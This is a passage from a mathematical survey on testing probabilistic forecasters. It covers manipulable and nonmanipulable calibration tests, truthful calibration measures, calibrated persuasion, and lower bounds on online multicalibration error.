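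Some familiar tests do not meet the first condition. Lehrer notes that an honest expert can fail a test that checks calibration separately at each exact forecast value. Suppose the true probabilities lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and never repeat. Each forecast value then appears on only one day, when the outcome is either 0 or 1, so the ECE is at least 0.4 even if every forecast equals the true probability. Using a fixed grid of forecast values solves this problem.

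Keeping the test secret does not necessarily help Alice either. Foster and Vohra point out that a secret test is like a random draw from the tests she might use, and if honest experts pass each of those, they also pass the mixture. To pass the mixture himself, Bob needs to know how likely Alice is to use each test.

### Tests that an uninformed forecaster fails

Each way around these results drops one of their assumptions. For instance, Alice can judge Bob's theory by forecasts that can't yet be checked against the weather. Olszewski and Sandroni give the example "If it rains tomorrow, then it will also rain the day after tomorrow." A future-dependent test may reject the theory today because of this prediction, before anyone knows whether it will rain tomorrow.

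Dekel and Feinberg (2006) proved that there are tests of whole theories that nobody can manipulate and that true theories are almost certain to pass. They assign each theory a set of infinite weather sequences, and the theory fails if the weather follows a sequence outside its set. If the theory is true, the weather is certain to follow a sequence in the set, but very few other theories, in a topological sense, give the set any chance. Their proof assumed the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics do not settle. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed such a test without this assumption.

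These tests are hard to use. Foster and Vohra note that even a version that always rejects after a finite time may take extremely long, and that how long depends on the forecaster. The tests also need forecasts that a weather service does not supply if it announces only tomorrow's chance of rain.

Comparing two experts is much more practical. The cross-calibration test of Feinberg and Stewart (2008) sorts the days by both experts' forecasts and checks each expert's calibration within every combination. Suppose that, in the alternating weather, one expert knows the pattern and the other always says 50%. It rains on every day when the first says 100% and the second says 50%, so the second expert fails. The tester doesn't need to think of checking odd days, because the first expert's forecasts identify them. A likelihood-ratio test is even quicker. After ten days, the first expert has given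 the observed weather a probability of 1, and the second has given it 1/1,024. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) proved that a test of this type identifies the informed expert within a fixed time.

The comparison works because the uninformed expert does not know how the rival will forecast. Foster and Vohra explain that someone who knew the rival's method would face an ordinary test and could pass it. The comparison also requires an informed expert. Olszewski and Sandroni showed in another paper that if neither expert knows the truth, both can still pass by producing false forecasts independently.

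A tester can also rely on limits to the forecaster's computing power. Fortnow and Vohra (2009) designed a test that treats the outcomes as a number followed by a list of its factors. If the factors are correct, the test fails any forecaster who did not give them a high probability. Checking a factorisation takes very little time, but an uninformed forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on ordinary computers. Computing limits also affect Lehrer's theorem, because if the list contains every rule that a computer could carry out, no computer can carry out the method that passes them all. But these limits do little to protect a tester who uses multicalibration on a list of ordinary length, because there is a fast algorithm for passing it.

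Finally, Alice may know something about the process that generates the outcomes. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and their co-authors (2009) assume that this process can be learned from data and that, after enough learning, new data hardly change predictions about the distant future. In their test, the expert names a date by which he or she will be able to predict long-run frequencies sharply. Informed experts pass this test, while uninformed ones cannot. But if the assumption is wrong, an honest expert may fail. If the assumption is too strong, Alice may not need an expert. Olszewski and Sandroni note that if she knew the outcomes were independent draws from one distribution, she could estimate the probabilities herself.

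### What passing shows

Perhaps it doesn't matter whether the forecaster knows anything. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, a 2009 paper by Olszewski and Peski, observes that the literature on testing experts does not specify how anyone benefits from learning whether an expert is informed. In statistical decision theory, information is valuable because it improves decisions. Perdomo and Recht argue for defensive forecasting on similar grounds. They accept that the forecaster only corrects past errors, but prove that forecasts that pass suitable tests lead to decisions about as good as those of any rule in a chosen class.

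For the Brier score, the proof needs only one identity. Let $c_t$ be the forecast that some simple rule would have made in round $t$. Then

$$\sum_t(p_t-y_t)^2-\sum_t(c_t-y_t)^2=2\sum_t(p_t-c_t)(p_t-y_t)-\sum_t(p_t-c_t)^2.$$

The last term can only help the forecaster. The term before it is at most twice the sum of two gaps, one for the test with weight $p_t$ and one for the test with weight $c_t$. A forecaster who keeps both gaps small therefore scores almost as well as the rule, or better. Perdomo and Recht extend the result to other bounded losses that satisfy a continuity condition.

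Over 10,000 days of the alternating weather, if both gaps are at most 100, the forecaster's Brier score exceeds the rule's by at most 0.04. If the tests compare the forecaster only with constant forecasts, the best rule is to forecast 50% every day, which scores 0.25. The forecaster is then guaranteed a score of at most 0.29, and someone who always forecasts 50% meets that bound with no gap. If "odd days" is also on the list, the rules include forecasting 100% on odd days and 0% on even ones. This rule scores 0, so the forecaster must score 0.04 or less. The constant forecaster now fails because they have a gap of 2,500 on the odd days.

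An uninformed forecaster can do well on the longer list. The table applies Lehrer's method to the first six days, starting with a forecast of 50%. In one column, the inspector compares the average forecast with the frequency of rain over all days only. In the other, the inspector also compares them over the odd days.

| Day | Weather | Forecast, all days checked | Forecast, odd days also checked |
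|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | Dry | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | Rain | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | Dry | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | Rain | 0% | 100% |
| 6 | Dry | 100% | 0% |

When "odd days" is not on the list, the method copies yesterday's weather, which is always wrong here. Adding it makes the forecaster right every day from the third on, though the method and the weather are the same in both columns. The forecaster still knows nothing about the weather, but whoever put "odd days" on the list supplied the knowledge that made the forecasts right.

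Perdomo and Recht accept this limit. They write that calibration "doesn't mean much" beyond giving users a shared way to read the numbers, and that defensive forecasting is useful only when compared with a meaningful baseline. Their most extreme example concerns quantiles. Suppose a forecaster must name an amount each day so that the actual rainfall stays below it on 90% of days. The forecaster can achieve this exactly, without looking at the weather, by naming an impossibly large amount on nine days out of ten and a negative amount on the tenth. Tests that also check the frequency separately for different forecast amounts rule out this trick.

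Others conclude that passing shows only that the forecasts agree with the record, and Recht comes close to this view. In a lecture post, *Calibrated Games* (Theory of Computing Report, 2026), he writes that "cooking the books isn't the same as clairvoyance". Foster and Vohra make a similar distinction. Calibration on a countable list of rules guarantees that the forecasts will eventually agree with past outcomes. A stronger property, merging, guarantees that they will agree with future outcomes, but it requires calibration on every rule, not just countably many.

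Someone who wants to know whether a listed rule would have done better over the same period can rely on the tests, whoever made the forecasts. But an employer can't use them to judge whether the forecaster understands the weather well enough to answer a question not on the list. In the alternating climate, adding "odd days" to the list makes the forecasts far more useful, but after the second day it also makes the uninformed forecaster's record identical to an expert's.

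A change in the weather could again separate a forecaster who knows nothing from one who knows how the outcomes are generated. In *Defensive forecasting*, Vovk and his colleagues ran their method on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. The forecasts stayed near 0.5 during the random bits and fell fairly quickly once the zeros began. When the ones began, the forecasts rose but lingered around 0.5 before rising further. Each time, the method had to make errors before it could adjust, whereas a forecaster who knew how the sequence was made could have adjusted immediately.

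## Is honest reporting the forecaster's best strategy?

A forecaster can pass calibration tests without knowing anything. One who knows the true conditional probabilities can pass by reporting them, but can often get a lower measured error by reporting something else.

Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, showed this with a sequence that repeats three rounds: a fair coin flip, an outcome that is certain to be 0 and one that is certain to be 1. Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, rearranged the sequence into three long blocks, one for each type of round. If each block has 100 rounds, for example, the honest forecasts are 1/2 for the coin flips, 0 for the next 100 rounds and 1 for the last 100.

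If 56 of the flips give 1, the forecasts of 1/2 implied 50 events, so the honest forecaster has a gap of 6 and an ECE of 6/300 = 0.02. A strategic forecaster also forecasts 1/2 for the flips, but then reports 1/2 in 12 of the rounds that are certain to be 0. The 112 rounds with forecast 1/2 now contain 56 events, so the ECE is 0. If the flips gave only 44 ones, the forecaster could report 1/2 in 12 rounds of the last block instead. The later blocks are long enough to correct any result of the flips, so the strategic forecaster's ECE is always 0, while the honest forecaster's averages about 0.013.

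This correction makes the forecasts worse. In 12 rounds the forecaster knows the outcome and reports 1/2 anyway. The Brier score rises from 0.083 to 0.093, because its refinement part rises by 0.0112 while its calibration part falls by only 0.0012.

### Adding the blocks as subsets

A tester who also checks each block separately can see where the forecaster made the extra forecasts of 1/2. The table gives the calibration error on each subset, in rounds, when 56 of the flips give 1.

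| Subset | Honest forecaster | Strategic forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 6 | 0 |
| Coin flips | 6 | 6 |
| Certain zeros | 0 | 6 |
| Certain ones | 0 | 0 |

The strategic forecaster cannot change the error on the coin flips after they are over, and trying to offset that error creates a new one among the zeros. The largest error is 6 for both forecasters, so they have the same multicalibration error of 0.02. The errors on the three blocks add up to 6 for the honest forecaster and 12 for the strategic one. If the total also includes the error on all rounds, both have 12. Lying no longer helps, but a tester who looks only at the largest error still gives the forecaster no reason to be honest.

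This is an illustration, not a theorem, because the forecaster could also misreport during the coin flips. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that misreporting can greatly reduce the smooth calibration error, which is measured with only those tests that change gradually with the forecast. For independent outcomes with probabilities bounded away from 0 and 1, the honest forecaster's total error is of order $\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds, while another strategy keeps the error below a power of $\log T$.

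A simple strategy achieves part of this reduction. Over 10,000 coin flips, the forecaster reports 52.5% whenever there have been more ones than the forecasts implied, and 47.5% otherwise. This pulls the difference between the number of ones and the sum of the forecasts back towards zero. At the end, the size of that difference averages about 5 rounds, compared with about 40 for an honest forecaster. The strategic forecaster also has an error of about 125 rounds at each of the two forecasts, in opposite directions. But a smooth test can weight forecasts of 47.5% and 52.5% differently by at most 0.05, so these errors add only about 6 rounds to the smooth calibration error, for a total of about 11.

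Whether testing on subsets prevents dishonest reporting depends on which subsets the tester checks. The proofs of lower bounds on multicalibration error over time use subsets chosen to penalise forecasts that differ from the true probabilities, but an ordinary list of subsets may not include these.

### Completeness, soundness and truthfulness

Haghtalab and colleagues set out three requirements for a measure of calibration error:

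- **Completeness:** accurate forecasts have a small error. The error is zero if every forecast equals the outcome. If a coin gives 1 with probability $\alpha$ and the forecaster always reports $\alpha$, the average error per round goes to zero.
- **Soundness:** inaccurate forecasts have a large error. The average error per round stays away from zero if every forecast is the opposite of the outcome, or if the forecaster always reports some $\beta$ different from $\alpha$.
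- **Truthfulness:** for every distribution of outcomes, reporting the true conditional probabilities gives the lowest expected error.

Satisfying only some of these requirements is easy. A measure that is always zero is complete and truthful but not sound. The Brier score is sound and truthful but not complete, since even the best forecaster of fair coin flips scores 0.25, no matter how many flips are forecast.

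Haghtalab and colleagues checked the existing measures and found none that was complete, sound and at least approximately truthful. The table gives their results for the main measures. For those that are not truthful, it describes the total error over $T$ rounds on an example where honest reporting scores badly.

| Measure | Complete | Sound | Honesty compared with the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
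| ECE | Yes | Yes | Order $T$ against 0 |
| Smooth calibration error | Yes | Yes | Order $\sqrt T$ against 0 |
| Distance from the nearest calibrated forecasts | Yes | Yes | Order $\sqrt T$ against 0 |
| Proper scoring rules | No | Yes | Honesty is best |
| Subsampled smooth calibration error | Yes | Yes | Within a constant factor |

The last measure, which the paper introduces, includes each round with probability 1/2, computes the smooth calibration error on the included rounds, and averages the result over all possible selections. The forecaster therefore cannot know which past errors will need correcting.

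The three-block example shows how much subsampling helps. Only the forecast 1/2 has error there, so the smooth calibration error is the size of the gap at 1/2. Without subsampling, this error averages 4.0 rounds for the honest forecaster and 0 for the strategic one. With subsampling, the averages are about 2.8 and 2.1. The strategic forecaster's error rises because a random half of its balanced record is usually unbalanced.

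Lying still gives a lower error, but Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the honest forecaster's expected error is never more than a constant factor above the lowest possible. They compare both with the amount of randomness in the outcomes,

$$\sigma=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t p_t^*(1-p_t^*)}\Bigr],$$

where $p_t^*$ is the true conditional probability in round $t$. (The full proof adjusts this definition when there is very little randomness.) The honest forecaster's error is at most of order $\sigma$. Whatever a forecaster reports, the outcome differs from the forecast by at least 1/2 with probability at least $p_t^*(1-p_t^*)$. If this happens $N$ times, randomly including or excluding those rounds creates an imbalance of order $\sqrt N$. No strategy can avoid these misses, so every strategy has an error of at least order $\sigma$.

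Subsampling resembles multicalibration in that both check parts of the record. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, also draw this connection and describe multicalibration as an incentive to report the true probabilities for each combination of features. They mention this as related work, without proof. However, multicalibration takes the largest error over a chosen list of subsets, whereas subsampling averages over every possible set of rounds.

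### Truthful measures in the batch setting

In the batch setting, the forecaster reports on every case before seeing any outcomes and so cannot correct for earlier luck. An honest forecaster can still have a higher measured error than someone who reports less information. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with $n$ cases whose true probabilities are $1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$. With 10,000 cases, honest forecasts have an expected ECE of about 0.33, because each forecast occurs only once and is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1. Forecasting 1/2 for every case gives about 0.003. Sorting the forecasts into ten bins reduces the honest forecaster's error to about 0.01, which is still about three times the error from forecasting 1/2 for every case.

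Merging forecasts can never increase ECE. Let $E_v$ be the signed error, in number of events, at the forecast value $v$. ECE sums the absolute errors $|E_v|$. If a forecaster replaces every forecast with the average forecast, the error becomes $|\sum_v E_v|$, which is at most $\sum_v |E_v|$. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that the calibration measures then in use all have this property, whatever the outcomes are.

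They also found a simple way to remove the advantage. Divide the cases into bins without looking at the outcomes, and square the total error in each bin. If the forecasts are $r_i$ and the outcomes are independent with true probabilities $p_i^*$, then for a bin $B$

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i\in B}(r_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]=\Bigl(\sum_{i\in B}(r_i-p_i^*)\Bigr)^2+\sum_{i\in B}p_i^*(1-p_i^*).$$

The last term, summed over the bins, has the same total no matter how the forecasts sort the cases. The other term on the right is zero for honest forecasts, so no report has a lower expected error. The usual squared version of ECE divides each bin's squared error by the size of the bin, so the contribution of chance grows with the number of bins, and a forecaster can gain by using fewer bins.

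Hartline and colleagues' measure uses two bins separated at a random point between 0 and 1, averages over that point, and divides by the square of the number of cases. It is complete, sound and exactly truthful. Lu and colleagues extended the method to more than two possible outcomes and tested it on different versions of an image classifier. With a standard calibration error, changing the number of bins from 5 to 2,000 reversed the relationship between measured calibration and predictive quality. The relationship stayed the same with the truthful measures.

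Under a truthful measure, the forecaster may still have very little reason to be honest. In the example with 10,000 cases, always reporting the average true probability, which is almost exactly 1/2, gives the same expected error as reporting every probability correctly, because the sum $\sum_i(r_i-p_i^*)$ over all cases is zero either way. If the cases are a random sample from a population in which the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, honest reporting has a lower expected error, but the difference is small (0.000017 against 0.000025).

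Measuring error on subsets makes the difference much larger. The identity above also holds within any subset defined by features, so the sum of squared errors over a list of subsets is another truthful measure. Suppose the list contains the 5,000 cases with the lowest probabilities. The constant forecast implies 2,500 events there, but only about 1,250 are likely to occur, which adds about 0.0156 to its measured error. The honest forecaster's error on this subset is less than 0.00001. This reasoning does not show that the largest error over the subsets would also be a truthful measure.

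The identity fails in the sequential setting because a forecaster can base later reports on earlier outcomes. In the three-block example with 56 ones, the squared total error is 36 for the honest forecaster and 0 for the strategic one, regardless of where the dividing point between the two bins is set.

### Measures that protect decisions

People act on forecasts, so one might want a measure that limits how much they can lose by trusting them. Kleinberg and colleagues proposed U-calibration for this purpose. It measures the most that anyone who treats the forecasts as true probabilities could lose beyond what they would have lost with the best constant forecast. Qiao and Zhao showed that limiting these losses conflicts with truthfulness.

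For example, suppose that every day's true chance of rain is close to 50%, and that the forecaster honestly reports these chances. After a wet day, all later chances are slightly higher than that day's, and after a dry day they are slightly lower. At the end, some threshold lies above the forecasts for all the wet days and below those for all the dry days. Someone who carried an umbrella only when the forecast was above this threshold would have made the wrong choice every day, whereas carrying it every day would have been right about half the time.

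Any measure that reflects this person's loss must assign the honest forecaster a total error of order $T$. But the weather is almost indistinguishable from fair coin flips, so a complete measure should assign a much smaller error to a forecaster who always says 50%. Qiao and Zhao prove that if this smaller error is of order $\sqrt T$, a measure that bounds everyone's losses cannot be even approximately truthful for all distributions.

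The example depends on differences in probability far too small to matter in practice. Qiao and Zhao therefore also consider true probabilities with some random noise. Their measure, the step calibration error, is the largest gap on any set of rounds with forecasts at or below some threshold:

$$\sup_{\alpha}\Bigl|\sum_{t:\,p_t\le\alpha}(y_t-p_t)\Bigr|.$$

A small error guarantees that anyone who trusts the forecasts loses little compared with using a constant forecast. When the error is computed on a subsample, the honest forecaster's error is within a constant factor of the best possible if the outcomes are independent. If the outcomes are dependent but each true probability contains noise of size $c$, the factor is of order $\sqrt{\log(1/c)}$, apart from a small added term.

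### Exact truthfulness is impossible over time

These sequential measures are only approximately truthful. In August 2026, Gokul and colleagues proved that no sequential measure can be complete, sound and exactly truthful, even if the outcomes are independent. They use a stronger form of completeness and soundness. The expected error must go to zero for every calibrated distribution of forecasts and outcomes, and must stay away from zero for every miscalibrated one.

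A forecaster can sometimes lower their expected calibration error by lying. This is easiest to see for a measure that ignores the order of the rounds. Suppose $n$ fair coin flips are followed by $n$ rounds in which the outcome is certain to be 1. With probability $2^{-n}$, every flip gives 0. The honest forecaster's record then looks badly miscalibrated, because the event never happened after a forecast of 1/2. But if the forecaster keeps reporting 1/2 in the remaining rounds, the event happens in exactly half of the rounds with that forecast. A forecaster who lies only when every flip gives 0 therefore has a lower expected error than one who is always honest.

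For the general proof, Gokul and colleagues compare two kinds of record. In a calibrated record, every outcome is a fair coin flip and every forecast is 1/2. To get a miscalibrated record, change the forecast to 1 wherever the outcome is 1, so that only zeros follow a forecast of 1/2. If the records are long enough, a complete and sound measure gives the miscalibrated kind a higher expected error. The argument then has four steps:

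1. Change the calibrated record into the miscalibrated one a round at a time, starting with the first round. At some round $m$, the change must increase the expected error.
2. The change affects round $m$ only if its outcome is 1, when it replaces the forecast 1/2 with 1. There must therefore be some particular history of the first $m-1$ rounds after which 1/2 gives a lower expected error than 1, given that the outcome is 1 and all later rounds are coin flips.
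3. Construct a new sequence in which the outcome of round $m$ is certain to be 1. Before it, use a fair coin flip wherever that history has the forecast 1/2 and a certain one wherever it has the forecast 1. After it, use only fair coin flips.
4. Let the forecaster be honest in every round, with one exception: if that exact history occurs, report 1/2 in round $m$. The history has a positive probability, so this strategy has a lower expected error than honesty.

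The measure may treat rounds differently according to their position, so the theorem also applies to a measure that checks fixed blocks of rounds as subsets, as long as it is complete and sound. Dewasurendra independently obtained related impossibility results in 2026.

An exactly truthful measure cannot satisfy even the earlier, weaker versions of completeness and soundness, which consider only constant forecasts. Suppose a coin gives 1 with probability 3/4. Gokul and colleagues prove that an exactly truthful measure must give the honest forecast of 3/4 an expected error at least a third as large as it gives a constant forecast of 1/2. The error of the honest forecast therefore cannot vanish unless the error of the wrong forecast does too.

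But the guaranteed gain from lying is tiny. The proof shows that some strategy gains at least $2^{2-T}/T$ times the difference in expected error between the two kinds of record. For $T = 300$ rounds, this factor is less than $10^{-91}$.

Gokul and colleagues also construct measures for which honesty is very nearly optimal. They start with an existing measure $\mathrm{Err}$, ignore any error up to a threshold $\tau$, and add a small multiple of the Brier score $B$:

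$$\max(\mathrm{Err}-\tau,\,0)+\lambda B.$$

Let $V$ be the average of $p_t^*(1-p_t^*)$ over rounds and possible histories. This is an honest forecaster's expected Brier score, and no strategy has a lower one. Honest forecasts rarely exceed the threshold, so their expected excess is at most $\eta V$ for some very small $\eta$. The honest forecaster's total expected error is therefore at most $(\eta+\lambda)V$, while every strategy's is at least $\lambda V$, so honesty is within a factor of $1+\eta/\lambda$ of the best strategy. If we use the smooth calibration error and set $\tau=\lambda=T^{-1/4}$, then $\eta$ is at most $e^{-\sqrt T/32}$ once the record is long enough, so the factor approaches 1 very quickly.

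In the three-block example, $\tau$ and $\lambda$ are both about 0.24. The honest forecaster's calibration error of 0.02 is well below the threshold, so only the Brier score matters. The measure is about 0.0200 for the honest forecaster and 0.0224 for the strategic one. But a forecaster who always reported probabilities 20 points too high would also stay below the threshold, and only the weighted Brier score would reflect the mistake. With a million rounds, the threshold falls to about 0.03.

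### Information that the tester cannot see

Testing on subsets cannot stop a forecaster from leaving out information that the tester does not have. If the tester sees the same features for every case, the only subset to check is the whole record, so multicalibration is just calibration. Testing on a rich class of subsets can force forecasts close to the true probabilities conditional on the features that define those subsets, but not on anything else the forecaster knows.

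A forecaster may have good reason to withhold the rest. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study how much an expert can influence clients who trust the forecasts as long as they are calibrated. The expert benefits from the clients' actions, like a financial analyst who earns a commission when clients buy.

In one of their examples, the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8. Honest forecasts are 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one, and in the long run each occurs half the time. The expert can also stay calibrated with forecasts of 60% and 40%. To do this, the expert reports 60% with probability 2/3 when the true probability is 80%, and with probability 1/3 when it is 20%. It then rains on

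$$\tfrac23\times0.8+\tfrac13\times0.2=0.6$$

of the days with a 60% forecast. By symmetry, it rains on 40% of the others. Forecasts of 100% and 0% would fail, because the expert has no set of days on which rain is certain or impossible.

Jain and Perchet study processes that are stationary and ergodic, which means that their statistical behaviour does not change over time and can be learned from one long record. They prove that a calibrated expert can produce a given distribution of forecasts exactly when it is a mean-preserving contraction of the distribution of honest forecasts. The expert may pool days with different true probabilities, as long as the forecast for each pool equals the average true probability in that pool, but cannot make the forecasts more precise than honest ones.

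Suppose that the expert works for a company that hires out umbrellas, and customers hire one whenever the forecast is at least 60%. With honest forecasts, they do so on half of all days. The company does best by reporting 60% on every day with a true probability of 80%, which is half of all days, and on half of the days with a true probability of 20%, which is another quarter. The average over this pool is

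$$\frac{0.5\times0.8+0.25\times0.2}{0.75}=0.6.$$

The company reports 20% on the remaining days. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but customers now hire umbrellas on 75% of days. Jain and Perchet show that the forecaster's best calibrated strategy always has this form, with each report depending only on that day's true probability and possibly a random draw. In their own example, a financial app earns more when users spend longer on it, and does best by giving accurate but imprecise forecasts.

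Knowledge is valuable to such an expert even though a calibration test does not detect it. An uninformed expert facing a stationary, ergodic process can learn the long-run frequency and then always report roughly that number. In this example the forecast would stay near 50%, and nobody hires an umbrella at that forecast.

Subsets limit how the expert can pool days. If the tester separates the days after rain from the days after dry weather, perfect multicalibration requires that, within each subset, each forecast equal the average true probability of the days that receive it. Every day has a true probability of 80% in one subset and 20% in the other, so only honest forecasts meet this requirement. The company's forecasts have a size-weighted error of 0.1 on each subset.

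The company can still cheat a little if the test has a tolerance. If the test allows an error of 0.02, the company can report 60% instead of the true 20% on 5% of all days, since $0.05\times0.4=0.02$. Customers would then hire umbrellas on 55% of days instead of 75%, but still more often than with honest forecasts.

The expert may also know more than yesterday's weather. Suppose a barometer shows that the chance of rain is 95% on half of the days that follow a wet day and 65% on the other half. If the tester can't see the barometer, the expert can report 80% on all of these days and pass every check on the two subsets.

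### Paying by a proper scoring rule

With the Brier score, the expert gains by using the barometer even if the tester doesn't know about it. A report that differs from the true conditional probability raises the expected score by the square of the difference, so reporting 80% instead of 95% or 65% adds $0.15^2=0.0225$ on each of those days. The increase is the same whatever happened earlier, so the expert never has a reason to adjust a report to make up for past luck. A payment that decreases in proportion to the total squared error makes honest reporting the best strategy for a forecaster who has no other interest in the reports.

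The umbrella company can profit from a false forecast, so the penalty for error has to outweigh that profit. Reporting 60% on a day with a true probability of 20% adds $0.4^2=0.16$ to the expected squared error. If the false forecast earns the company an extra £1, a penalty of more than £6.25 per unit of squared error removes the incentive. Setting the right penalty therefore requires knowing how much the company gains from lying. A calibration test doesn't require that knowledge, but within each subset it lets the company give the same forecast to days with different true probabilities, as long as the forecast matches their average.

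Customers also can't tell from the Brier score whether they can take the forecasts at face value. In the alternating weather, the badly calibrated forecasts of 75% and 25% scored far better than the calibrated forecast of 50%. A tester can use the score to decide what to pay the forecaster and check calibration on subsets to decide whether customers should rely on the forecasts. If the forecaster must correct every chance deviation to pass the calibration check, however, they again have a reason to lie. Setting the tolerance above the error that honest forecasts usually leave removes most of that reason, though it also leaves room for small deliberate errors.

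## How small can multicalibration error be made over time?

The sequential algorithm based on Blackwell's theorem keeps the total multicalibration error over $T$ rounds to order $T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors. For more than two decades, this was also the best known rate for plain calibration, which checks only the set of all rounds, but researchers have now improved that rate slightly. Collina and her co-authors proved in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (January 2026) that no algorithm can improve the rate for multicalibration. The two problems differ because a forecaster can lower its plain calibration error by misreporting probabilities, whereas a multicalibration tester can choose subsets that penalise misreporting.

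### Plain calibration

Fair coin flips are enough to force a total calibration error of order $\sqrt T$, and misreporting the probability does not reduce it. Over 10,000 flips, switching between forecasts of 47.5% and 52.5% instead of always forecasting 50% lowered the smooth calibration error, but it raises the ordinary calibration error from about 40 rounds to about 250.

Other sequences force a larger error. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (*Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, 2024) proved a lower bound on the error of order $T^{0.54389}$, which holds even if the adversary never sees the forecasts. They also proved that a forecaster can guarantee an error of order $T^{2/3-\varepsilon}$ for some very small positive $\varepsilon$.

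The forecaster can reduce its multicalibration error by misreporting the true probability. Suppose that past forecasts of 40% were too low, and that today's true probability is 35%. If the forecaster reports 40% today, the overestimate offsets part of the earlier error. The analysis first assumes that the forecaster knows each day's true conditional probability, then uses the minimax theorem to remove this assumption.

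Dagan and colleagues use a game to study how much error such offsetting can remove. It is played on a row of $n$ cells, each standing for a small interval of probabilities. A plus in a cell means that forecasts there have been too low, and a minus means too high. In each round, an opponent points to an empty cell. The forecaster may erase any minuses to the left of that cell and any pluses to its right, and must then put a sign in the cell. Erasing a plus corresponds to reporting more than the true probability until the old error is gone. The opponent tries to have as many signs as possible left at the end. If the forecaster can always keep the number of remaining signs to order $n^{1-\delta}$ after $n$ rounds, the calibration error is at most of order $T^{2/3-\delta/18}$.

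Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, found a better strategy for the game and a more efficient way to turn it into forecasts. Their bound, of order $T^{0.662942288}$, is the first with an explicit exponent below 2/3. The improvement is so small that, if the constants were equal, the new bound would be half the old one only after about $10^{81}$ rounds. The minimax step gives no fast algorithm, but Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, made the forecaster efficient by replacing that step with estimates of the true probabilities and a Blackwell-style correction.

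The best possible rate for smooth calibration is now known to be $\sqrt T$, which defensive forecasting achieves. Coin flips alone do not force an error this large, because the forecaster can reduce its error by misreporting the probability. Qiao and Zheng (2024) forced an error of order $T^{1/3}$ with an adversary who flips fair coins until a moment that depends on the record so far, and then repeats one outcome. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) raises this lower bound to $\sqrt T$.

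### Three subsets that make misreporting costly

The January 2026 proof uses a sequence in which the features give the true probability of rain. In round $t$, the forecaster and the tester both see a number $x_t$, and it then rains with probability $x_t$, independently of everything else. The numbers cycle through a grid between 1/4 and 3/4 with spacing $1/m$, where $m$ is about $T^{1/3}$. For $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ rounds, the grid is 25%, 26% and so on up to 75%, and each of the 51 values occurs about 19,600 times.

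The tester divides the rounds into three subsets by comparing the forecast $p_t$ with $x_t$, using a small margin $\eta$:

- the forecast is too high, $p_t\ge x_t+\eta$;
- the forecast is too low, $p_t\le x_t-\eta$;
- the forecast is nearly honest, $|p_t-x_t|<\eta$.

The subset a round belongs to therefore depends on the forecast as well as the features. The table compares three forecasters over a million rounds, with a margin below half a percentage point. The first is honest. The second sorts the 51 values into 17 groups of three neighbours and reports the middle value of each group, so 25%, 26% and 27% all become 26%. The third always reports 50%. The entries are approximate expected errors, in rounds.

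| Forecaster | All rounds | Too high | Too low | Nearly honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2,700 | 0 | 0 | 2,700 |
| Middle of three | 1,600 | 3,300 | 3,300 | 900 |
| Always 50% | 380 | 64,000 | 64,000 | 56 |

The honest forecaster has the highest plain calibration error, because chance deviations at 51 separate forecast values add up. Merging forecasts lets these deviations cancel but creates errors on the first two subsets. The honest forecaster has the lowest multicalibration error, which is the largest of the errors on the three subsets.

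The theorem covers every possible strategy. In a round where the forecast is too high, $p_t-y_t$ has a conditional mean of at least $\eta$, so the errors from these rounds accumulate on average. Errors from forecasts that are too low accumulate in the same way, with the opposite sign. If $D$ is the number of rounds outside the nearly honest subset, the expected errors on the first two subsets sum to at least $\eta\,\mathbb{E}[D]$, and the expected multicalibration error is at least half that. When $D$ averages $T/4$ or more, the expected error is at least $\eta T/8$. The proof takes $\eta$ to be a small multiple of $T^{-1/3}$, which makes this bound of order $T^{2/3}$.

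If $D$ averages less than $T/4$, most forecasts are nearly honest. For each grid value $x$, let $N_x$ be the sum of $x-y_t$ over the nearly honest rounds in which $x_t=x$. The margin is less than half the grid spacing, so no forecast value can be nearly honest for two different values of $x$. The chance errors for different true probabilities therefore cannot cancel, and the error on the third subset is at least

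$$\sum_x |N_x|-\eta T.$$

The forecaster could still try to keep $N_x$ small by choosing which rounds are nearly honest, for example by reporting honestly until the chance errors cancel and misreporting from then on. But each nearly honest round adds at least 3/16 to the expected square of $N_x$, because the outcome is unpredictable given $x$. For grid values that together make up at least half of all rounds, at least half of the occurrences are nearly honest in expectation. If such a value occurs $L$ times, $\mathbb{E}[N_x^2]$ is at least $3L/32$. A bound of order $L^2$ on the fourth moment shows that this average does not come only from rare, extremely large deviations, so $N_x$ typically has size of order $\sqrt L$.

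With $L$ of order $T/m$ and about $m/2$ grid values, the total is of order

$$m\sqrt{T/m}=\sqrt{mT}=T^{2/3}.$$

For a small enough margin, subtracting $\eta T$ removes at most half of this. The constants in the proof are far smaller than those in the table.

Honest reporting is thus within a constant factor of the best strategy on this sequence. The paper notes a conceptual similarity to truthful calibration measures, although it calls the settings incomparable. The honest forecaster has an error of order $T^{2/3}$ even though it knows every true probability. An algorithm that knows nothing about the weather can guarantee an error of the same order, up to logarithmic factors, on any sequence, so a tester cannot identify the expert from the rate alone.

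### Subsets that depend only on features

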